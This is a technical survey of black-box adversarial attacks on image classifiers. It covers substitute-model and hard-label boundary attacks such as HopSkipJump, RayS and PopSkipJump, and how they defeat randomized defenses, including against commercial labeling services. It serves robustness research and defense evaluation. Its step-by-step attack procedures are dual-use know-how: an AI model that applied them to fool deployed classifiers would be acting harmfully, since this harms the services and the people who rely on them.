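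The effect of having more starting data is hard to judge from the table, because the number of queries changes too. An attacker who starts with 500 images and doubles them four times submits 8,000, while one who starts with 50,000 submits 800,000. The attacker with fewer images could run more rounds, but that might not help much. Papernot and colleagues found that extra rounds raised transfer by only 3 to 9 points at moderate budgets and slightly lowered it at large ones.

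Whether full access to the training data is realistic depends on who trained the target. Anyone can download CIFAR-10, but if a hospital trains on its own private scans, a stranger would struggle to find a good replacement for them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* lists the need for data that closely resemble the target's as a drawback of substitute attacks.

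Image generators may reduce this obstacle. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) trains a substitute using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. With 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.9% accurate, the substitute reached 88.8%. With the same number of queries, five earlier methods scored between 10.7% and 13.4%, little better than guessing among ten classes. But this target returned scores as well as labels, and results were worse when it returned only labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) also describes an attack that starts without data and matches earlier ones with about a hundredth of the queries. These results measure how well the substitute imitates the target on ordinary images. Papernot's experiments with nine architectures suggest that better imitation also improves transfer, but measuring the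 improvement would require an actual attack.

### Nine defenses under the mixed attack

*Beware the Black-Box* applies the mixed attack to nine defenses, most of them published at leading machine-learning conferences. Mahmood and colleagues used the same datasets as the barrier-zone study and, for nearly every defense, the same networks. They ran the pure attack and five versions of the mixed attack, in which the attacker had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. For each attack, they made targeted and untargeted adversarial examples with the usual six methods.

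They measure each defense by how much it raises robust accuracy over the undefended network under the same attack. They call a gain below 25 percentage points marginal, and seven of the nine defenses fell below that against the attacker with all the training data. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results against the untargeted momentum attack, which left the undefended network with a robust accuracy of 25.9%. For defenses with several versions, it lists the version with the largest gain.

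| Defense | Method | Gain in robust accuracy (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones | several networks must agree | +66.7 | −17.1 |
| The Odds are Odd | statistical test flags suspicious images | +31.9 | −21.4 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms | random changes to the image | +18.4 | −17.7 |
| Feature Distillation | modified JPEG compression | +13.8 | −21.5 |
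| ComDefend | neural compression and reconstruction | +8.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution Classifier | pooled scores from randomly altered copies | −1.0 | −9.6 |
| Error Correcting Output Codes | redundant coding of the classes | −3.0 | −3.7 |
| Ensemble Diversity | networks trained to differ | −11.2 | +1.5 |
| k-Winner-Take-All | discontinuous jumps inside the network | −12.4 | −5.3 |

Four of the defenses did worse than no defense. On Fashion-MNIST, seven of the nine again fell short of 25 points, but Barrage of Random Transforms passed instead of The Odds are Odd. Only Buffer Zones, the forerunner of the barrier-zone defense, passed on both datasets. Three of the paper's four authors had proposed Buffer Zones, so a test by another group would be useful.

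A gain of 25 points is a modest requirement, since the momentum attack would still succeed on about 49% of CIFAR-10 images. The measure also does not account for lost clean accuracy. Feature Distillation gained 13.8 points on the images it classified correctly before the attack, but it classified only 71.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.8% for the undefended network. Across all images, accuracy under attack was about 28% with the defense and 24% without it.

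The gain also depends on how often the attack fools the undefended network. Buffer Zones gained only 20.0 points against the attacker with 1% of the data because that attacker rarely fooled the undefended network. The defense's robust accuracy was 99.3% against this attacker, compared with 92.6% against the one with all the data. A small gain against a weak attacker therefore doesn't mean the defense is weak, and robust accuracy should appear next to the gain.

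### Substitutes that guide a search

The mixed algorithm stops querying once the substitute is ready, but newer attacks keep querying and use the substitute to choose the queries. The attack in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the original image and searches for the direction in which the nearest wrong label lies. Measuring the distance in any one direction takes a series of queries, so the attack selects promising directions to try. It does this by combining the gradients of substitute models with random directions, using queries to estimate how much each should contribute.

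Even a mediocre substitute can help, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions capture little of the true gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, 100 random directions together capture on average about 3% (100/3,072) of the true gradient's squared length. A substitute's gradient whose cosine with the true one is only 0.3 captures 9% (0.3²) by itself. Ma and colleagues report that their attack is significantly more query-efficient than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search by estimating gradients at a "lookahead" direction based partly on the path so far. One version of its attack uses several substitutes and does better still. These searches still need consistent answers from the target, so a defense that randomizes its answers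 could disrupt them.

Attackers can also learn in advance what successful perturbations look like. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several such methods. One of them, DifAttack, trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that fool a classifier from those that determine how the image looks. It then keeps the appearance features fixed and uses queries to adjust the others.

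*Contract And Conquer* (2026) stays closer to the mixed algorithm. It trains a smaller substitute to imitate the target, attacks the substitute with white-box methods, and gradually shrinks the region it searches for an adversarial example. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this finds an adversarial example for the target within a fixed number of iterations, even when the target returns only hard labels. No such example exists if the target correctly labels every image within ε of the original. The assumptions have to rule that case out, so the proof doesn't show that every defense will fail.

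## The boundary attack

From a hard label, an untargeted attacker learns only whether the target still classifies the image correctly. A small change to the image usually reveals nothing, because the label nearly always stays the same. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, point out that small changes are informative only near the decision boundary, where they can flip the label. A boundary attack therefore begins by finding the boundary.

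Finding a point on the boundary is easy. The attacker takes the original image and any image that the target mislabels, and blends the two. The label must change somewhere on the line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the crossing down to about a thousandth of the line, and twenty to about a millionth. But if the search started from random noise, the image at the crossing may still look very noisy. It is harder to find where the boundary passes closest to the original.

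### A random walk

Brendel and colleagues solved this with a random walk, which they named the Boundary Attack. It starts from a noise image that the target mislabels, or for a targeted attack from any image of the chosen class, and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random change, with a length that is a small fraction of the current distance to the original.
2. Adjust it so that the new image is exactly as far from the original as before. This is a sideways move.
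3. Query the result. If the target still mislabels it, move slightly toward the original and query again.
4. If the target mislabels that image too, continue from it. Otherwise go back to the previous position.

The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward steps as it runs. Close up, a smooth boundary looks flat, so about half the random sideways steps should stay on the mislabeled side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curvature and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward step in the same way, and stops when that step shrinks nearly to zero.

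On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack changed images slightly less than two white-box attacks, C&W and DeepFool. On three ImageNet networks, it changed them less than C&W but more than DeepFool. It therefore finds changes about as small as those from attacks that use the gradient, but it takes a long time. Each rejected move uses a query, and the attack makes no further use of the result, although a rejection also indicates which way the boundary lies.

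### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put those discarded answers to use. Let φ(x) be +1 if the target mislabels image x and −1 if it labels it correctly. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the B images x + δu_b, where δ is a small distance. The estimate of the direction that leads most directly away from the correct class is

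v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Each copy that lands on the mislabeled side adds its direction to the sum, and each copy that lands on the correct side adds the opposite of its direction, so every term points toward the mislabeled side. The parts of these terms that run along the boundary are equally likely to point either way, so they tend to cancel out.

The full attack on an image x* runs as follows:

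1. Mix random noise into x*, increasing its share until the target mislabels the result.
2. Run a binary search between that image and x* to reach the boundary, ending on the mislabeled side.
3. Estimate the direction v from B shifted copies.
4. Step along v. The first step to try is the current distance to x* divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. Halve it until the target mislabels the new image.
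5. Return to step 2 with the new image.

The step along v usually moves the image away from the original, but it helps because it leads deeper into the mislabeled region. From there, the next binary search follows a different line back toward the original and meets the boundary at a closer point.

When the attack limits the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean distance, it steps along the signs of v. In this case, its binary search clips every pixel to within a shrinking distance of the original rather than blending two images.

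### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and the target mislabels it whenever a + 2b is greater than 1.15. The attacker doesn't know this rule. The target labels the original image, (0.2, 0.2), correctly, but the attacker has found that it mislabels (1.0, 0.2).

The binary search queries (0.6, 0.2), which gets the correct label, then (0.8, 0.2), which gets a wrong one, then (0.7, 0.2), which gets the correct one. The attacker stops at (0.8, 0.2), at a distance of 0.6 from the original. With δ = 0.1 and four random directions, the next queries are:

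| Direction u | Image queried | Label | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.86, 0.28) | wrong | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.72, 0.26) | wrong | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−1, 0) | (0.70, 0.20) | correct | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.86, 0.12) | correct | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The sum is (0.2, 2.2) and the average is (0.05, 0.55). The best direction is (1, 2), so the estimate is about 21 degrees off. A step of length 0.6 in the estimated direction leads to (0.85, 0.80), which the target mislabels. Four more queries on the line back to the original end at (0.40, 0.39), which is 0.28 from the original. The closest point on the boundary is 0.25 from the original. Twelve queries have cut the distance by more than half.

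### The estimate in high dimensions

The estimate is much worse for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. If the boundary is flat, the average is the sum of a part in the true direction, with length √(2/(πd)) for an image of d values, and a random error of length about 1/√B. For d = 3,072 and B = 100, these lengths are 0.014 and 0.1, so the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about 0.14. The estimate therefore captures about 2% of the true direction's squared length. Exact slopes along the same 100 directions would capture the 3% given in the previous section, so using labels instead of scores makes the estimate only slightly worse here. The attack improves its estimate in later rounds by using more copies, with 100√t in round t, or 100 in the first round and 200 in the fourth.

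A large δ biases the estimate when the boundary is curved. But the binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, and if δ is smaller than the remaining gap, every copy gets the same wrong label and the average is just noise. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by d and run the binary search finely enough to match, which for CIFAR-10 takes 18 queries with the Euclidean distance and 24 with the per-pixel maximum. To reduce the noise when most of the copies fall on one side, they also subtract the average label from each label before summing.

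If the procedure uses the true gradient and the boundary is smooth, it provably converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The closest boundary point has this property, but other points can too, so the attack can converge to an adversarial example that is not the nearest.

### Early results by query budget

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the random walk on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value, for untargeted attacks on undefended ResNets:

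| Data | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random walk | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet | Random walk | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

After 1,000 queries, about 70% of HopSkipJump's CIFAR-10 examples were within 8/255 (0.031) of the original at every pixel. The random walk needed 20,000 queries to match that. This comparison somewhat favors HopSkipJump, because the random walk was designed to minimize Euclidean distance. HopSkipJump's examples are also closer to the originals in Euclidean distance after 1,000 queries (0.56, compared with 2.78 for the random walk), but the gap is smaller after 20,000 (0.13 compared with 0.27).

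A thousand queries are enough for only about five rounds of HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. Targeted attacks need more queries. On ImageNet, the median change for targeted attacks was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, well above the limit in most studies.

Gradient masking hardly slows the attack. Defensive distillation, an early form of gradient masking, trains a second network on the scores of the first, which leaves the second with nearly useless gradients. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled a distilled network on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000.

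### RayS

RayS searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, without estimating a gradient. Chen and Gu observed that strong attacks under a per-pixel limit usually change every pixel by the full amount, so the attacker only has to decide whether to brighten or darken each one. Each direction is therefore a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value.

There are 2³⁰⁷² such lists for a CIFAR-10 image, far too many to try. RayS starts by brightening every pixel, then tries flipping the signs of the whole image, then of each half, each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip only if the boundary is closer in the new direction. This works because neighboring pixels often need the same sign.

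Most flips take a single query. RayS first queries the image at distance r in the new direction, where r is the distance to the boundary in the best direction so far. If the target labels that image correctly, RayS drops the flip. Otherwise, it runs a binary search to measure the new, shorter distance.

Take an image with four pixels, and suppose that the label flips once 3p₁ − p₂ + 2p₃ − p₄ exceeds 0.6, where pᵢ is the change to pixel i. Brightening all four pixels by r gives 3r, so the boundary is at r = 0.2. RayS then tries these flips:

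| Flipped | Sum at distance r | Distance to boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | −3r | never reached | drop |
| Pixels 1 and 2 | −r | never reached | drop |
| Pixels 3 and 4 | r | 0.6 | drop |
| Pixel 1 | −3r | never reached | drop |
| Pixel 2 | 5r | 0.12 | keep |
| Pixel 3 (with 2 flipped) | r | 0.6 | drop |
| Pixel 4 (with 2 flipped) | 7r | 0.086 | keep |

Seven checks and two binary searches reduce the distance from 0.2 to 0.086. The final signs (+, −, +, −) match those of the four coefficients, so this is the direction FGSM would compute from the gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, prove that under certain assumptions the block search also approaches FGSM's direction on real networks, which are not linear.

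RayS has no step sizes to tune, which makes it convenient for checking defenses. Chen and Gu ran it on several defended models with high published robust accuracy and found accuracy as much as 28 percentage points lower than under the white-box PGD attack.

### Hard-label attacks in 2026

The attacks that followed RayS keep its lists of signs and save queries in other ways. *ADBA* (2024) compares two candidate directions at the same distance from the original image instead of precisely measuring the boundary distance for every promising direction. If only one fools the target, that one is better. If both do, the attack shortens the distance until one fails. A refined version uses the median of the typical distribution of boundary distances to choose a test distance that separates the two candidates with few queries.

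Liu and colleagues' DPAttack improves the starting direction. Networks tend to be most sensitive to the patterns, coarse or fine, that vary most in ordinary images. Without any queries, DPAttack measures this variation in the original image, generates noise with the same mix of patterns, and uses the noise's signs as the starting direction. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary was 0.069 in these directions, compared with 0.533 in RayS's starting direction. The attack then flips the signs in groups of pixels that follow the pattern of the noise, instead of dividing the image into equal blocks.

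These are the success rates for untargeted attacks on 200 images, against that same network with ε = 0.05:

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% |

The paper also lists HopSkipJump, with a success rate of only 21% after 5,000 queries. This is hard to believe, because Chen and colleagues measured a median change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so the attack should succeed on well over half of the images at ε = 0.05. The 2026 comparison may have run HopSkipJump with unsuitable settings, so DPAttack's lead over RayS and ADBA is better evidence of progress than its lead over HopSkipJump.

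Larger models take more queries to fool. Against a CLIP model, which was trained on image-caption pairs, DPAttack succeeded on 50% of images within 100 queries, 78.5% within 1,000, and 100% within 40,000. It also changed the labels that four commercial services gave to ImageNet photographs. At ε = 0.05 it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. Labeling services choose among many overlapping names, so changing their top label may be easier than fooling a classifier with ten distinct classes.

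Targeted attacks remain much harder, partly because the attacker first has to find any direction that leads to the chosen class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, took the signs of the difference between the original and an unrelated image, and followed that direction. It reached the chosen class 21% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet. With an image of the chosen class instead, the rates rose to 39% and 10%. Their attack makes many altered copies of such an image, tests the direction of each with one query, and hands the first that works to RayS's block search. These are its success rates on undefended networks, next to the best of the five earlier attacks in their comparison:

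| Data | ε | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Best earlier attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

The ImageNet budget of 0.2 is very generous, at 51 of the 255 brightness steps. Using 30 examples of the chosen class instead of one raised the success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

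### Why a target with fixed answers gives way

In the barrier-zone study, HopSkipJump reduced the robust accuracy of the undefended networks to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, while RayS reduced it to 2% and 9%, respectively. Mahmood and colleagues describe HopSkipJump's query budget only as variable, so these results don't show which attack is more efficient. The zeros are plausible because the study's CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 is more than twice the median change that HopSkipJump needed after 1,000 queries in the original experiments, and six times the median after 5,000.

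These networks are deterministic, so the same image always gets the same label and the attacker can rely on every answer. A binary search always closes in on a real boundary crossing, because the labels at its two ends differ. The error in HopSkipJump's estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√B as the attacker queries more copies. An adversarial example also stays adversarial once found, so the best distance so far never increases. If the target's labels varied randomly, a single misleading label could send a binary search into the wrong half.

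The attack therefore progresses steadily as it makes more queries, and a defense that only hides its gradient or scores cannot stop it. Several deterministic defenses in the study, including Ensemble Diversity and a pair of networks with different architectures, also ended at 0% on both datasets.

Running the boundary attack for longer does not always make it succeed. It can only find adversarial examples that exist, and it can get stuck at one that is not the closest to the original image. If a defense moves the boundary farther than ε from most images, the attack will fail on those images even if the defense's outputs are consistent. For example, an adversarially trained network, which is deterministic, kept a robust accuracy of 96% on Fashion-MNIST.

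### What the attack costs

A boundary attack has to start again for every image. By the previous section's estimate, a mixed attack on CIFAR-10 uses as many queries as RayS would use on 25 or 80 images if it reached its query limit on each. Newer boundary attacks use far fewer queries per image, which raises that number of images. DPAttack averaged 180 queries per image in the ImageNet test where it succeeded every time. If it needed as many on CIFAR-10, a mixed attack would have to cover about 1,400 or 4,400 images before it used fewer queries than DPAttack.

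The queries also take time, because many depend on earlier answers. HopSkipJump can send its shifted copies all at once, but each step of a binary search needs the result of the previous one. RayS works almost entirely in sequence. Services may also limit the query rate. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute for Google's image service in 2019. At that rate, 10,000 queries take five and a half minutes. Attacking 1,000 images would take almost four days at 10,000 queries each, or 100 minutes at 180 queries each.

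Finally, many of the queries are near-duplicates, which a service can look for. In each round, HopSkipJump submits at least 100 slightly different copies of one image. For a CIFAR-10 image at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the original, the published formula gives each copy a shift of length about 0.001, or roughly 0.00002 per pixel value, while one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 0.004. If a service accepts only such files, rounding would erase the shifts and make nearly all the copies identical. The attacker would have to use larger shifts and accept a less accurate estimate. RayS avoids most of this problem because it changes every pixel by the same amount, which stays above one brightness step until the search is almost finished.

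## How randomized defenses disrupt boundary attacks

A boundary attack relies on an image getting the same label every time it is submitted. Randomized defenses make a new random choice at each query, so the same image can be labeled "frog" on one query and "deer" on the next. This mainly affects images near the decision boundary, which are the ones a boundary attack submits. Most ordinary images lie far enough inside their class to get the same label almost every time.

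### Noise, resizing and a random choice of network

The simplest randomized defense adds noise to the incoming image x. The target classifies x + σv, where v holds a new random number for every pixel value, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.02, a pixel value typically changes by about five of the 255 brightness steps. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, report that even small noise neutralizes most query-based attacks and barely reduces accuracy.

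The defense from Xie and colleagues resizes each image to a random size and adds a blank border of random width, so the object reaches the network at a slightly different scale and position each time. The defender doesn't retrain the network on such images, which makes the defense easy to install but hurts accuracy.

Mul-Def randomizes the network rather than the image. The defender trains a first network on ordinary images, then trains each later network on those images plus adversarial examples made against every earlier network. The finished defense drops the first network and picks one of the others at random for each query.

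Mahmood and colleagues ran both of their boundary attacks on Xie's defense and Mul-Def. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05:

| Target | HopSkipJump | RayS | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 2% | 92.8% |
| Xie | 84% | 85% | 70.6% |
| Mul-Def, four networks | 83% | 70% | 87.1% |
| Mul-Def, eight networks | 88% | 74% | 85.6% |

Xie's defense scores highest against the stronger attack in each row, at 84%, but it falls behind both versions of Mul-Def after accounting for lost clean accuracy. It classifies about 59% of all test images correctly under attack, compared with 61% and 63% for the two versions of Mul-Def. On Fashion-MNIST, the lowest robust accuracies were 63% for Xie's defense and 66% and 70% for Mul-Def.

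### What false labels do to the search

If one label in ten is false, the chance that all ten steps of a binary search are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For the 24 steps that HopSkipJump takes on CIFAR-10 under a per-pixel limit, the chance is 8%.

An early error in the search does the most damage. Suppose the true label change lies 70% of the way from the original image to the starting image. The first query, at 50%, should return the correct label and move the search toward the starting image. If it returns a wrong label instead, the search moves toward the original. Every later query then returns the correct label, so the search settles at the 50% point, which the target classifies correctly. The attack then estimates a direction from a point too far from the boundary. If the true change lay at 30% and the first query returned the correct label by mistake, the search would also settle at 50%,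 on a mislabeled image much farther from the original than necessary.

Real defenses often give false labels close to the boundary but rarely far from it. The early steps of a binary search are therefore usually correct, and an error in a late step shifts the final point only slightly. False labels affect the direction estimate more, because all its queries are close to the boundary.

HopSkipJump averages φ(x + δu) · u over B random directions u, where φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. If each label flips with probability ν, the expected answer is

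(1 − ν) · φ + ν · (−φ) = (1 − 2ν) · φ

The useful part of the average shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ν, while the random error keeps its length of about 1/√B. To get the same precision, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many copies:

| Share of labels flipped (ν) | Multiple of queries | Copies in HopSkipJump's first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 123 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 156 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 400 |
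| 0.4 | 25 | 2,500 |

At ν = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and no number of copies is enough.

Randomness can also make the attack's final image unreliable. HopSkipJump returns an image very close to the boundary, where the next random draw may restore the correct label. Over thousands of queries, the target will also mislabel by chance some images that it usually classifies correctly, and an attack that keeps the closest mislabeled image tends to keep those. The barrier-zone study's definition of success averages over the defense's random choices, so an image that the target misclassifies on half of the draws counts as half a success.

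When the noise is small, an attacker who expects this can overcome it by changing the image slightly more. With σ = 0.02 and a flat boundary, the target mislabels an image on the boundary half the time, an image 0.02 beyond it 84% of the time, and an image 0.04 beyond it 98% of the time. If the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, the attacker can reach 98% by adding 0.04 to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that addition is much less than one brightness step per value.

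### The size of the attacker's shifts

How often labels flip while the attacker estimates a direction depends on both the attacker's random shifts and the defender's noise. In d dimensions, a random shift of length δ moves the image by only about β = δ/√d along the direction that leads across the boundary. The defender's noise moves it by about σ along the same direction. The label depends on the sum of the two, so if β is much smaller than σ, the noise determines nearly every label. For a flat boundary, the attacker needs 1 + (σ/β)² times as many shifted copies of the image to estimate the direction as precisely as without noise.

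With its published setting, HopSkipJump shifts its copies of a CIFAR-10 image by a β of only about 0.00002 when the image is at a distance of 3 from the original. Against noise with σ = 0.02, the attack would need about 1.3 million times as many copies as it would without noise. It fails against small noise mainly because this setting makes the shifts so small.

The attacker can change the setting. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, found that much larger shifts hardly affect HopSkipJump on targets without randomness. The shifts they chose make β equal to 1% of the distance to the original, which gives these multiples for σ = 0.02:

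| Distance to the original | Published shifts | Larger shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 million | 1.4 |
| 0.56 | 37 million | 14 |

The multiple grows as the attack gets closer to the original image, but the attacker may not need to get very close. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, the study's full budget, puts it at a distance of 2.8 from the original, where the multiple is about 1.5.

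RayS changes every pixel value by the same visible amount, so noise should disturb it less than it disturbs HopSkipJump. This may be why RayS was the stronger attack against Mul-Def, and against Xie's defense on Fashion-MNIST.

### The adversarial examples still exist

A boundary attack can fail because no adversarial example lies within the budget or because the attack cannot find one. The second reason must explain much of the boundary attack's failure against Xie's defense and Mul-Def, because the pure attack, with the same ε, fooled Xie's defense and the four-network Mul-Def on nearly two thirds of CIFAR-10 images.

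Three versions of the barrier-zone defense show the same thing more directly. When two fixed networks had to agree on a label, HopSkipJump succeeded on every image. When the defense drew two networks at random from a pool of eight for each query, HopSkipJump succeeded on 1% of images and RayS on 24%. When all eight networks had to agree, with no random draws, HopSkipJump succeeded on 61%.

Any image that makes all eight networks agree on the same wrong label also fools every pair that the random version could draw. The eight-network version classifies 75.7% of clean images correctly, so HopSkipJump's success rate against it implies that such adversarial examples exist for about 46% of the whole test set. That is equivalent to 54% of the images that the random version classifies correctly, which make up 85.0% of the test set. An attacker who could find these examples would therefore reduce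 the random version's robust accuracy to at most about 46%, far below either measured figure.

### Majority votes

Behind every randomized defense there is a classifier without randomness, which gives each image its most frequent label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that both have the same decision boundaries. The attacker can consult this hidden classifier by submitting an image several times and taking the majority label. The table shows how often the majority is wrong:

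| Error of a single label | 3 queries | 9 queries | 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 25% | 15.6% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 15.4% |

If each query has a 10% chance of returning the wrong label, a ten-step binary search succeeds 35% of the time with one query per step, and 99% of the time with a majority vote over nine. A defender could make repeated queries useless by deriving the random choice from the image itself, so that identical images always get the same label, but the attacker could then get a new random choice by slightly altering one pixel between queries.

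An attacker can check especially easily whether an image fools Mul-Def, because the defense's randomness has only a few possible outcomes. If one of four networks still classifies the image correctly, 16 queries will reveal this with 99% probability. For eight networks, it takes 35 queries. The attacker can stop at the first correct label, so most failed candidates need fewer. The attacker can therefore run an ordinary boundary search for images that fool every network, using at most 16 or 35 times the usual number of queries. Such images may lie farther from the original image than those that fool a single network, so this calculation gives the number of queries needed for consistent answers, not the success rate.

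However, voting is an inefficient way to estimate a direction. At a 10% error rate, taking three votes on each copy triples the number of queries, while using 1.6 times as many copies, each perturbed in a new direction, is enough to restore the original precision. Voting also wastes queries on images far from the boundary, whose labels are already reliable.

Some defenses take a majority vote before returning a label. Region-based classification picks random points in a small box around the image, labels each one, and returns the most common label. In the original HopSkipJump experiments on handwritten digits, the attack fooled this defense on 82% of images within ε = 0.3 after 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack tailored to the defense. Random labels near the boundary made the binary search unstable, so the experiments used a coarser search,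 and the attack converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary networks. These results are weak evidence about Xie's defense or Mul-Def, because the internal vote removes most of the randomness before the attacker gets a label. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that such votes burden the service and can help an attacker estimate gradients more accurately.

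### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rebuilt HopSkipJump for targets with random answers. Their attack, PopSkipJump, measures the noise as it goes and buys only as many queries as that noise requires. Each round has four steps:

1. Search for the boundary on the line between the original and the current image. The attack assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along this line, with an unknown center, steepness and background error rate. It starts with all combinations equally likely, queries the point whose label should be most informative, updates the probabilities, and repeats.
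2. Stop the search when another ten or so queries would save fewer than that many in the direction estimate.
3. Calculate how many shifted copies would give the same expected precision as HopSkipJump gets on a target without randomness, and estimate the direction from that many.
4. Step in that direction and start the next round.

For step 3, let C be the expected cosine between the estimated and the true direction. The number of copies needed is about

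n = C² / (1 − C²) · (d − 1) / α²

where α measures how strongly the label depends on the shift. For a sharp boundary with error rate ν, α² is (2/π) · (1 − 2ν)², which gives the multiples calculated above.

PopSkipJump omits HopSkipJump's check that each step ends on a mislabeled image, because confirming a label under noise takes many queries and the noisy search works from either side of the boundary.

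In one test on handwritten digits, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the labels. The table shows the median distance to the boundary in the directions that each attack found, divided by the square root of the number of pixels:

| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, 3 votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

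PopSkipJump used at most 1.4 times as many queries as plain HopSkipJump, while HopSkipJump with voting used about three times as many. Taking three votes almost restored the attack's performance at 5% noise, but at 10% noise the distance was still twice as large.

The researchers also tested actual randomized defenses on 500 digit images and 500 CIFAR-10 images. The defenses were Gaussian noise on the input, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Even at high noise, PopSkipJump made about as much progress per round as HopSkipJump does on the same networks without a defense. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defenses "offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks".

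That conclusion holds for an attacker who can make enough queries. PopSkipJump adds queries to each round as the noise grows, and at high noise it may need a million for one image. HopSkipJump, at its published settings, uses about 13,000 for the 32 rounds in these tests, so PopSkipJump may need up to about 80 times as many.

Random cropping and resizing closely resembles Xie's defense, and dropout resembles Mul-Def in that each query uses a different network. But dropout's networks are variations on one trained network, while Mul-Def trains each of its networks separately on adversarial examples. The result for Xie's defense is therefore more likely to apply to random cropping and resizing than the result for Mul-Def is to apply to dropout.

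### Random-noise defenses and attackers who adapt

Most research on random noise concerns score-based attacks, where the attacker's choice of shift also matters. Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of queries such an attack needs. The bound grows with (a + 0.71)², where a is the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's shift. Noise as large as the shift raises the bound about sixfold, and noise ten times as large about 230-fold.

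They also warn that earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise because it ignored attackers who enlarge their shifts. When the noise and the shift were both 0.01, NES, an attack that estimates gradients from scores, failed on almost no images. But shifts that are too large make the gradient estimate inaccurate. On an ImageNet network, raising the shift from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

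Qin and colleagues argue that averaging repeated queries gives the attacker only limited help. Their upper bound on the attacker's error stays above zero however many times the attacker repeats a query, but the actual error could be smaller than the bound. In their CIFAR-10 test, ten repeats and ten times the query budget reduced NES's failure rate only from 48.4% to 34.2%. But the attacker in that test kept a shift of 0.001, which was too small against noise of 0.02. In a separate comparison on another CIFAR-10 network, they tuned both the shift and the number of repeats. Against the same noise, NES then failed on only 5% of images, compared with 1% without a defense.

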